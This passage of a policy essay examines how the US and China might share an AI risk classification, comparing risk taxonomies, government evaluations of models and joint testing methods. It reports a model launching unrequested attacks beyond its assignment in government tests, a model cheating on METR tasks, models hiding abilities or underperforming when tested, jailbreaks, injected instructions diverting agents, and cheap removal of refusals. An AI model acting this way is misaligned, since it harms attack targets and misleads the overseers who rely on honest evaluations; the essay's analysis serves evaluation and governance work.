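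Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes work for the dialogue on misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under misuse, the two governments could agree on protected kinds of critical infrastructure and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She puts risk classification under malfunctions, along with test methods and incident reporting. She expects systemic risks to be the least politically sensitive, because both countries worry about children, employment and education.

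The three categories work well for planning an agenda but less well in an emergency, when nobody may know for days whether an intrusion was misuse or a malfunction. The incident channel would also need a category such as "AI-driven intrusion, cause unknown" for duty officers to use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean severe dangers from the most capable models. It lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers define their own risk tiers. METR (2025), an American research organisation, offers an example framework based on the code, in which the developer compares its results with those tiers and adds a safety margin for uncertainty before deciding whether to go ahead.

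DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" in much the European sense, as another name for frontier risk. A Chinese negotiator who follows DeepSeek's usage could apply the term to a model that helps make a pathogen, while a colleague who follows Xiao Qian's applies it to job losses. This misunderstanding is easy to fix because neither government has much reason to insist on one meaning.

The table shows which kinds of risk each scheme names. The Anthropic row covers only the two weapons thresholds, and the EU row covers only the four risks that the code specifies.

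| Scheme | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological weapons | Loss of control | Manipulation | Jobs and society | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NIST framework and 2024 companion | Yes | Yes | Only as human oversight | Yes, as information integrity | In part | No |
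| OpenAI's High and Critical | Yes | Yes | In part, as self-improvement | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Weapons and cyberattack are the obvious subjects to start a common list with. But a "yes" in the table means only that the subject appears, and two institutions can list the same subject for different reasons.

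### What 44 documents had in common

The most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts shows that they can differ a lot even where their wording is similar. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They took government texts from a policy database and a Concordia AI report, and added companies' white papers and model release papers. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

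Researchers fluent in both languages then read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by type of risk and approach to governance, using a scheme adapted from one at Georgetown University. Two authors separately judged how much the two countries agreed on each subject, then discussed their disagreements. They called the overlap strong if most of the material matched, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

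Among the risks, they found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how a system works. Overlap was moderate on bias, robustness, interpretability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. On governance, overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of people, and moderate on testing and outside audits.

The weak result on risk assessments matters most for a common classification. The study defines these assessments as identifying the sources of harm and the paths to it, and sometimes quantifying them. Officials in both countries shared many concerns but differed on how to judge them. The two strong results on risk concerned ordinary product quality, which is less relevant to the incident channel than weapons or cyberattacks are.

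Chemical weapons show what "moderate" can mean. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model could help an attacker beyond what was already available on the internet. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to name a nerve agent but helps with each laboratory step could pass a test for forbidden content and still fail one for dangerous assistance. Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless saw the two approaches moving closer, and the institute later moved hazardous chemicals into a category for red lines.

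The study acknowledges most of its limits. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, especially Biden's order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so much of the American side of the comparison has lost its official standing. The study also includes no formal measure of how consistently different people would have coded the same passages.

Positions have also changed since 2024. That year, Siddiqui and colleagues found little concern in China about mass persuasion by AI and much more in the United States, where OpenAI's policy covered it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. Three months later the Shanghai laboratory reported that most of the models it tested had reached its yellow line for persuasion. Chinese documents also became firmer on weapons. TC260 had deleted a mention of chemical and biological weapons from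 a draft standard in 2024, but in its 2025 framework it warned that terrorists might use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

### Grading GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is a good test of the schemes because OpenAI has already graded its risk. On 1 September 2026, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, the company rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

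The risk from GPT-6 Astra would fit within any scheme that covers cyberattack, but its cause is harder to classify. If a criminal got round the model's refusals, that would be misuse. However, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. That is a malfunction in the International AI Safety Report's terms, and TC260 has an entry for agents that attack on their own initiative. Astra therefore belongs in at least two categories, and a form with room for only one would lose information.

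The grades differ even more. OpenAI places Astra at the top of its scale because of what it can do. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, so they don't apply to Astra's hacking, and NIST has no levels. Astra might qualify as a "covered frontier model" under the government's classified benchmark, but no result is public.

A Chinese official who followed TC260 would have to ask what the customer plans to do with Astra. The model would score high on intelligence in any use, but a small firm's use of it to check its own code might still be rated at one of the lower risk levels. Giving the same model permission to change settings across a national power grid would probably be rated near the top. The official could therefore call Astra a "moderate" risk on the same day that OpenAI called it "Critical". The two ratings would not contradict each other, because the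 official would have graded only one use of the model.

Under the Shanghai framework, Astra's abilities would very likely put it past the yellow line for cyberattack. It is less certain whether it would cross the red line, because the grade also depends on who can use the model and how well its targets are defended. OpenAI's limits on access make it less likely to cross the red line. If someone stole and published the parameters, the model would be much closer to that line, or over it.

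DeepSeek's scale would put Astra at L3 if Astra counted as a frontier model, even if it couldn't hack at all. Once newer models overtook it, Astra could drop to L2 even if its hacking skills hadn't changed. But OpenAI's grade would stay at Critical unless the company revised its threshold or its judgement of the model.

The ratings also lead to different actions. OpenAI could release a model it rated Critical if it judged its safeguards sufficient. A developer following the Shanghai framework might have to stop a release at the red line, so the two labels are not equivalent even though both mark the top of a scale. DeepSeek's rule for L3 mainly restricts publishing a model's parameters, and OpenAI never intended to publish its own. The TC260 grade would guide the choice of safeguards for a particular product. Translating all of these as "highest risk" would mislead officials about what the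 other side was about to do.

These grades don't describe events. If a copy of Astra shut down three Chinese hospitals, the two governments would use their existing scales for cyber incidents. The American scale dates from 2016 and runs from level 0 to level 5, and the Chinese scale has four grades, from general to particularly major. Both grade an incident mainly by its consequences, whatever software caused it, so they may be a better starting point for the incident channel than any scheme for models. But they would miss an AI failure that had not yet done damage, such as a widely used model that was found to have been hiding its abilities from testers.

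### Political content

Part of the disagreement is about which risks count, and shared wording can't settle that. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. A researcher quoted by China Daily (2025) said the higher aim of that year's TC260 framework was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. American schemes may cover national security and human survival, but none of them treats a threat to the government's political authority as an AI risk.

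According to Choi, the list in the 2026 edition includes illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security and cognitive warfare (hostile attempts to shape what a population believes). These entries are the most likely to have enforceable rules behind them, so a Chinese developer has to take them seriously. In the United States, the constitution would make it difficult for the government to grade political speech.

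American officials also have political interests in what models say. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives. A model that follows the Chinese government's position on Taiwan could therefore do well in a Chinese content review and badly in an American evaluation. No common threshold could satisfy both governments, because they want opposite results.

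Under supply chains, TC260's list of inherent risks also includes countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software. Washington could hardly agree to this item, because it would make the Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing power a source of AI risk.

The two governments could leave these subjects to their national schemes. They can define cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control without referring to political opinions. Manipulation is harder to separate, since the Shanghai framework and the EU code both include it. The two sides might be able to agree on a narrow version, such as AI systems impersonating officials to steal money.

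## What an assessment would measure, and whether both sides could trust the result

Even if the two governments left political content to their national schemes and graded models only for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, officials on both sides would still have to believe the results. Existing tests give some evidence of how hard that would be. American and British government testers have examined Chinese models, and a laboratory in Shanghai has tested American ones.

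### The parts of an assessment

A full assessment has five parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

- *Capability* is what the model can do when testers try hard to bring it out, such as breaking into an imitation company network.
- *Unprompted behaviour* is what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as attacking a system outside its assignment.
- *Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Testers measure how often they work and how much effort it takes to get round them.
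- *Access* is who can obtain the model, and on what terms.
- *Harm* is the damage likely to follow, given what attackers could already do and how well their targets are defended.

A model's unprompted behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. In the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that training data with only 1 to 5% flawed examples could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A retrained model may therefore need a new assessment, even if it is no better at hacking than before.

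Safeguards are difficult to sum up in one figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The model refused most of the 30 test requests that had a plainly malicious purpose. It refused none of the ten tasks that stated no bad purpose but involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. Security firms do the same work to protect their clients, so a developer can't simply block it.

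Harm is the hardest part to measure. The CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, uses "uplift" to mean what a model adds beyond what a person could assemble from public sources. A confident but wrong answer provides no uplift. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers a sensitive question and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. It therefore tests safeguards and is a poor guide to how many people could make a weapon.

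Negotiators have no settled procedure to adopt for combining these parts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change.

### Why equal scores can deserve different grades

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, to be about equal in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports the same result on AISI's tests of specific hacking skills.

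Anthropic can watch how customers use Opus 4.6, filter dangerous requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. Z.ai gave up those options for good when it published GLM-5.2's parameters. GLM-5.2 is also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

These facts could justify a higher grade for GLM-5.2, but openness shouldn't raise a grade automatically. A hospital can use an open-weight model to check its own systems without sending data to a foreign company, and DeepSeek's scale rightly accounts for what is already free to download. An assessor would also have to consider how well Anthropic protects Opus 4.6 from theft.

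Even a closed model's risk grade depends partly on how soon others will release open-weight models that match it. AISI found that the best open-weight models now perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Chinese defenders benefit less from that time because Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing. An assessor in Beijing might therefore give a new American model a higher risk grade than an assessor in Washington would, without either making a mistake.

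### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its first large comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

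Gaps that wide are unlikely to come from small differences in set-up. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also has orders to assess the state of international AI competition. A Chinese official has an obvious reason to discount a safety grade from a body that works for one of the competitors, even if its testers were scrupulous.

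CAISI's next studies gave sceptics more to check. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks from a set it had chosen in advance, so its staff couldn't pick the tests the model did badly on. They held computing budgets and agent software constant. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to show they had installed the model correctly.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a statistical method designed for school examinations. The method assigns each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI estimated the abilities from the pattern of successes and failures and put them on a common scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten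 times as high. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, a model about eight months older.

V4 Pro matches American models only about two months older, according to DeepSeek's own figures. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

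V4 Pro may have seen some of the public problems in training, or it may be weaker at PortBench's task, which is rewriting programs in another language. Outsiders can't tell which, because the secrecy that keeps developers from training on CAISI's test also keeps critics from inspecting it.

Another criticism of the safeguard comparison for GLM-5.2 is that CAISI tested American models with the filters their developers run around them, but tested Chinese models without added filters. It did so because anyone who downloads a Chinese model can run it that way. The comparison therefore gives a fair picture of what an attacker could obtain, but is much less informative about the online service that Z.ai sells, which CAISI did not test.

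### Britain's comparison and the Kimi models

Britain has less at stake in the rivalry, but Beijing is unlikely to consider a close American ally neutral. For its July comparison, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

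AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to adapt its set-up to the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

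CAISI and AISI reached nearly the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking skills, which makes it less likely that CAISI biased that result against a Chinese product. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the second assessment had come from a country not allied with the United States.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work.

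The testers could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark when CAISI tested it. The difference is small, but if a threshold had been set at 23%, GLM-5.2 would have been below it in the first test and above it in the second.

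The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the model's weakness. The institutes measured only performance, so their results can't confirm how Moonshot trained it. But the American government both assesses Moonshot's products and accuses the company of copying American models, so Chinese readers may find it hard to separate the assessment from the accusation.

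MacCarthy and Schonander cite a separate published evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, which found that it refuses requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models do. They conclude that China's open models are riskier than American ones, which is a lot to conclude from one model.

The evaluation gives stronger evidence about open-weight models in general. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an expert tester cut K2.5's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, using less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of retraining. The model kept nearly all of its abilities. If refusals can be removed with so little money and time, a refusal rate is a weak basis for grading any open-weight model, wherever its developer is based.

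### Shanghai's tests of American models

On the Chinese side, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested American models. In July 2025 it measured 18 models, eight of them Chinese, against its yellow and red lines. The February 2026 update covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The laboratory applied the same lines to every model and did not find that American products were uniquely dangerous, so its work reads as less competitive than Lutnick's announcement.

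*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is least conclusive on biology and chemistry. In the first edition, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons, and said they would need a more detailed study of the threats. The February edition added no biology or chemistry tests.

The laboratory's cyber results are out of date. In February it reported that models solved easy and moderately difficult hacking problems but failed at those that needed lengthy planning, and rarely recovered from their own errors. By July, AISI and CAISI knew of four closed American models that had finished the 32-step attack. The laboratory also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and develops its own AI models, so an American critic could object to it much as a Chinese critic objects to CAISI.

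Another difficulty for Chinese testers is that outsiders normally reach a closed model through its public service, with its outer filters on. CAISI measured the abilities of leading American models with their filters off. A Chinese score for an American model may therefore reflect what an ordinary customer can do with it, while CAISI's score is closer to what a thief with a stolen copy could do.

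Ma (2026) also compared six models from the two countries in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*. According to the paper, it is unclear whether safety has improved along with ability, partly because evaluations are fragmented, with each covering one threat or one kind of input.

### How far a score depends on method

Even friendly testers can get very different numbers from the same model. METR measures a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR sets more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

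When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. A different treatment gave 71 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

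Two governments that set a threshold at 40 hours could use the same runs and still disagree about whether this model exceeds it. METR's usual rule is suited to testing whether the model can do honest work, but it is less suitable for judging danger, because a criminal wouldn't care how a model got into a bank. The cheating also shows what the model does unprompted, and an assessor could report it separately from the horizon.

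METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text of its post because METR had received sensitive information. That may be a reasonable condition for access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards, but a foreign government would still want to know whether OpenAI had asked METR to remove anything.

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on one day in September on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long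 conversations. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the standard harness.

Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

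OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. News reports, including TNW's, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness and the 99.9% did not. Both Astra scores are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing companies or countries, but the higher score matters more for grading danger, since an attacker would use whichever software worked best. A protocol for the two governments would probably have to require both.

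### How many runs would settle a threshold

Chance also affects a grade. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, and a later version finished 6 of 10. Suppose the two governments had agreed to rate a model "high" risk if it finishes more than half its runs. The first version would appear to be below the threshold and the later one above it.

Ten runs are only a sample of what the model would do over hundreds. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of completion rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If the true rate were 26%, six or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, six or fewer would be equally rare. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

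Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model passed the threshold. The tests also don't firmly establish that the later version was better. If both versions really finished 45% of their runs, the number finished in ten runs each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

Ten runs are enough in clear cases. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten runs, which gives a 95% interval with an upper end of about 45%, so it was below the one-half threshold on this test. A model that succeeded in nine of ten would be above it. Testers need more runs for results in between, and the number rises steeply as the true success rate approaches one half. The table shows roughly how many runs would give testers a four-in-five chance of showing, by the 95% interval, that a model is above the threshold.

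| True completion rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |

If the later Mythos version really finishes 60% of its runs, testers would need about 200 runs to be fairly confident of showing it. AISI estimates that a run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 200 would cost $17,000, less than ARC Prize spent on Astra's standard score. Runs with newer models may cost several times as much, but a government could afford them.

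More runs would not make The Last Ones more like a real company. It has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Two hundred runs would precisely measure a model's performance on one artificial network. Testing it on twenty different networks, as in the earlier example, would show more about its general hacking ability, but if it took control of 12 of them, the interval for its success rate would still run from about 36% to 81%.

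The two governments would also have to decide how to classify a model when test results are inconclusive. Neither Mythos version would be rated "high" if that rating required testers to show that a model finishes more than half its runs, but both would be if a lower rating required testers to show that it doesn't. Developers of models near the threshold would prefer the first rule. The governments could at least fix the number of runs beforehand, so that nobody stops testing when the results suit them.

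### Making a result believable to a rival

A common protocol would remove many honest disagreements by specifying the model's version and filters, the harness, the computing budget, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could build on methods they already share. Both have used Inspect, the British testing software, and have run models on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems.

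The international network of AI safety institutes has tried joint testing among governments on friendlier terms than the US and China. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models together, partly to learn how to do such work across borders. A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The participants found that the strength of safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They also checked AI graders against human reviewers and found the graders more reliable in some cases than in others.

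They concluded that testers need translations adapted to local culture and clearer instructions for human graders. A literal translation can turn a plainly dangerous request into an odd one, and that alone may change the model's refusal rate. CAISI reported that when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A US–China protocol would have to use both languages, even for nonpolitical subjects.

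A third exercise in 2025 examined AI agents, with one part covering cyberattacks and another covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the models' scores, so the exercise offers little evidence of how closely two laboratories' results would match. None of the exercises had American and Chinese government testers work on the same task.

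In parallel testing, each side would run the same protocol on the same model and exchange results before publishing them. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 is ideal for this because both laboratories can install identical copies without asking each other for access. If their scores differed, they could compare logs to find out why. Closed models are much harder to test this way. Anthropic, for example, would have to give Chinese testers a version of Mythos 5 without its filters, which neither the company nor Washington is likely to allow.

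A laboratory in a third country could test such a model for both sides and report only the grade. It would need computing power, expert staff, strong security and the trust of both governments, and few places have all of these. Singapore's institute has led tests in several languages, so it is a plausible candidate. But under the current American restrictions, it couldn't obtain Mythos 5 either.

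Sealed test sets address the suspicion that a tester has chosen questions to embarrass a rival. Each government would write some of the tasks in secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. After the test, it would reveal the tasks so the other side could check that they matched the code. Secrecy would prevent developers from training on the tasks beforehand, and a matching code would show that testers hadn't replaced them after seeing the scores. Once revealed, though, the tasks would be of little further use, and neither side could safely reveal questions about making a pathogen.

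The secure testing environments that Bucknall and colleagues considered might avoid that problem, especially if they hid the model's parameters from the testers as well. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without the owner handing it over. A similar fingerprint of the parameters could show that the tested model is the one the developer sells. None of these methods would detect a model that underperforms when it recognises a test.

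## How a scheme could be adopted by many countries

Even if testers in both countries accepted the grades, they would apply only to the United States and China. Sun wants a scheme that many more countries could accept. Those countries have a practical interest in one, since a model that can break into American and Chinese networks can also break into Kenyan ones. Other governments could join a scheme that the two powers had already agreed on, or help write one in a larger international body. They could also end up using one without a treaty if buyers and sellers of AI made it a condition of trade.

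### Two powers first, others later

If the United States and China started the scheme themselves, officials working for Bessent and He Lifeng would write the list, the levels and the thresholds, then invite other countries to sign. Each government would grade the models built on its own territory. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, would mostly receive other countries' grades. Its health ministry would learn that both powers had rated a model "high" before a Nairobi hospital bought it, and might get a warning after a serious incident. But Kenya would have no say in whether "high" begins at ten networks or fifteen. Either power could stop the process by refusing to negotiate, or later by refusing to revise a threshold.

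The United States and China could agree on a scheme first and then ask other countries to adopt it, since two delegations can agree faster than 193. Sun's idea of asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons applies the same approach on a smaller scale.

The next chance to involve other countries is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) lists China among the participants. Leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles, American guidelines on emerging technologies that ministers endorsed in September. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that all the participating members backed them, including China and Russia. The principles are non-binding guidance for governments to make rules sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for AI.

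The ministers also published a longer text, the G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026). In it they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over the governance of new technologies while taking part in international discussions. They also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", the closest the text comes to a common assessment. A joint American and Chinese offer to compare test methods would fit that phrase well, but a common scale would be harder to reconcile with the passage on sovereignty.

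At the ministers' meeting, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, cited recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. On that principle, he could accept a scale for rating incidents, but probably not one for rating models that haven't caused harm.

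The G20 is also a narrow group, and the United States has made it narrower. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that South Africa would not be invited to any meeting during the American G20 presidency (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*). Bessent has said he wants a "concentrated group" (TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*). South Africa is the only African country with its own seat, so an agreement reached in Doral would do little to show that developing countries accept it.

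### Drafting in a wider body

A larger body, such as the UN General Assembly, could write the scheme and ask the United States and China to adopt it. Countries such as Kenya would vote on the categories, and national institutes or a panel of experts would do the grading. Neither power has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions don't oblige anyone to follow a risk scale, and no outside body can test a closed model unless the developer gives it access. Either power can therefore block the scheme in practice by refusing to take part.

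The UN already has a body that could supply the science. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China voted in favour. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that Washington would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts.

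The panel published its first report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which range from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. They could probably help with a risk taxonomy or explain how far a given test can be trusted, but if they keep to this approach, they would leave thresholds to governments.

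Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members, companies, academics and civil society. The sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. In February the United States had called both the Dialogue and the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but it still sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

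The delegates did not produce a classification, and the forum gives them no power to impose one. Experts who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues later that month disagreed about its value. Some saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any sessions after that, although more than 500 of the written submissions made before the Geneva meeting included a request to continue the process (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)).

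By November, countries were divided even over supporting these two bodies. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so its objection doesn't mean that it opposes any UN role. But a common risk scale could lose the support of the same countries if they came to see it as one bloc's project.

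China has meanwhile set up its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which will have its headquarters there (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The next day Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. WAICO would be a natural place to work on the standards he wants. It is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although its members have pledged to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

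The experts convened by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was mostly for show. They said it had no clear commitments, no Western members and few African ones. The last point is doubtful, because Arab48's *بقيادة صينية: 29 دولة تؤسس منظمة دولية للتعاون في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists ten African states among the founders. The absence of Western members is the greater problem for a common scale. The United States is not a founder, and Lovelace's objection to bodies under authoritarian influence would apply more strongly to one that Beijing created and hosts.

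Smaller countries may prefer not to choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. A government in that position would benefit from risk grades that both sides recognise. If each side develops its own, the government might have to test the same hospital software twice.

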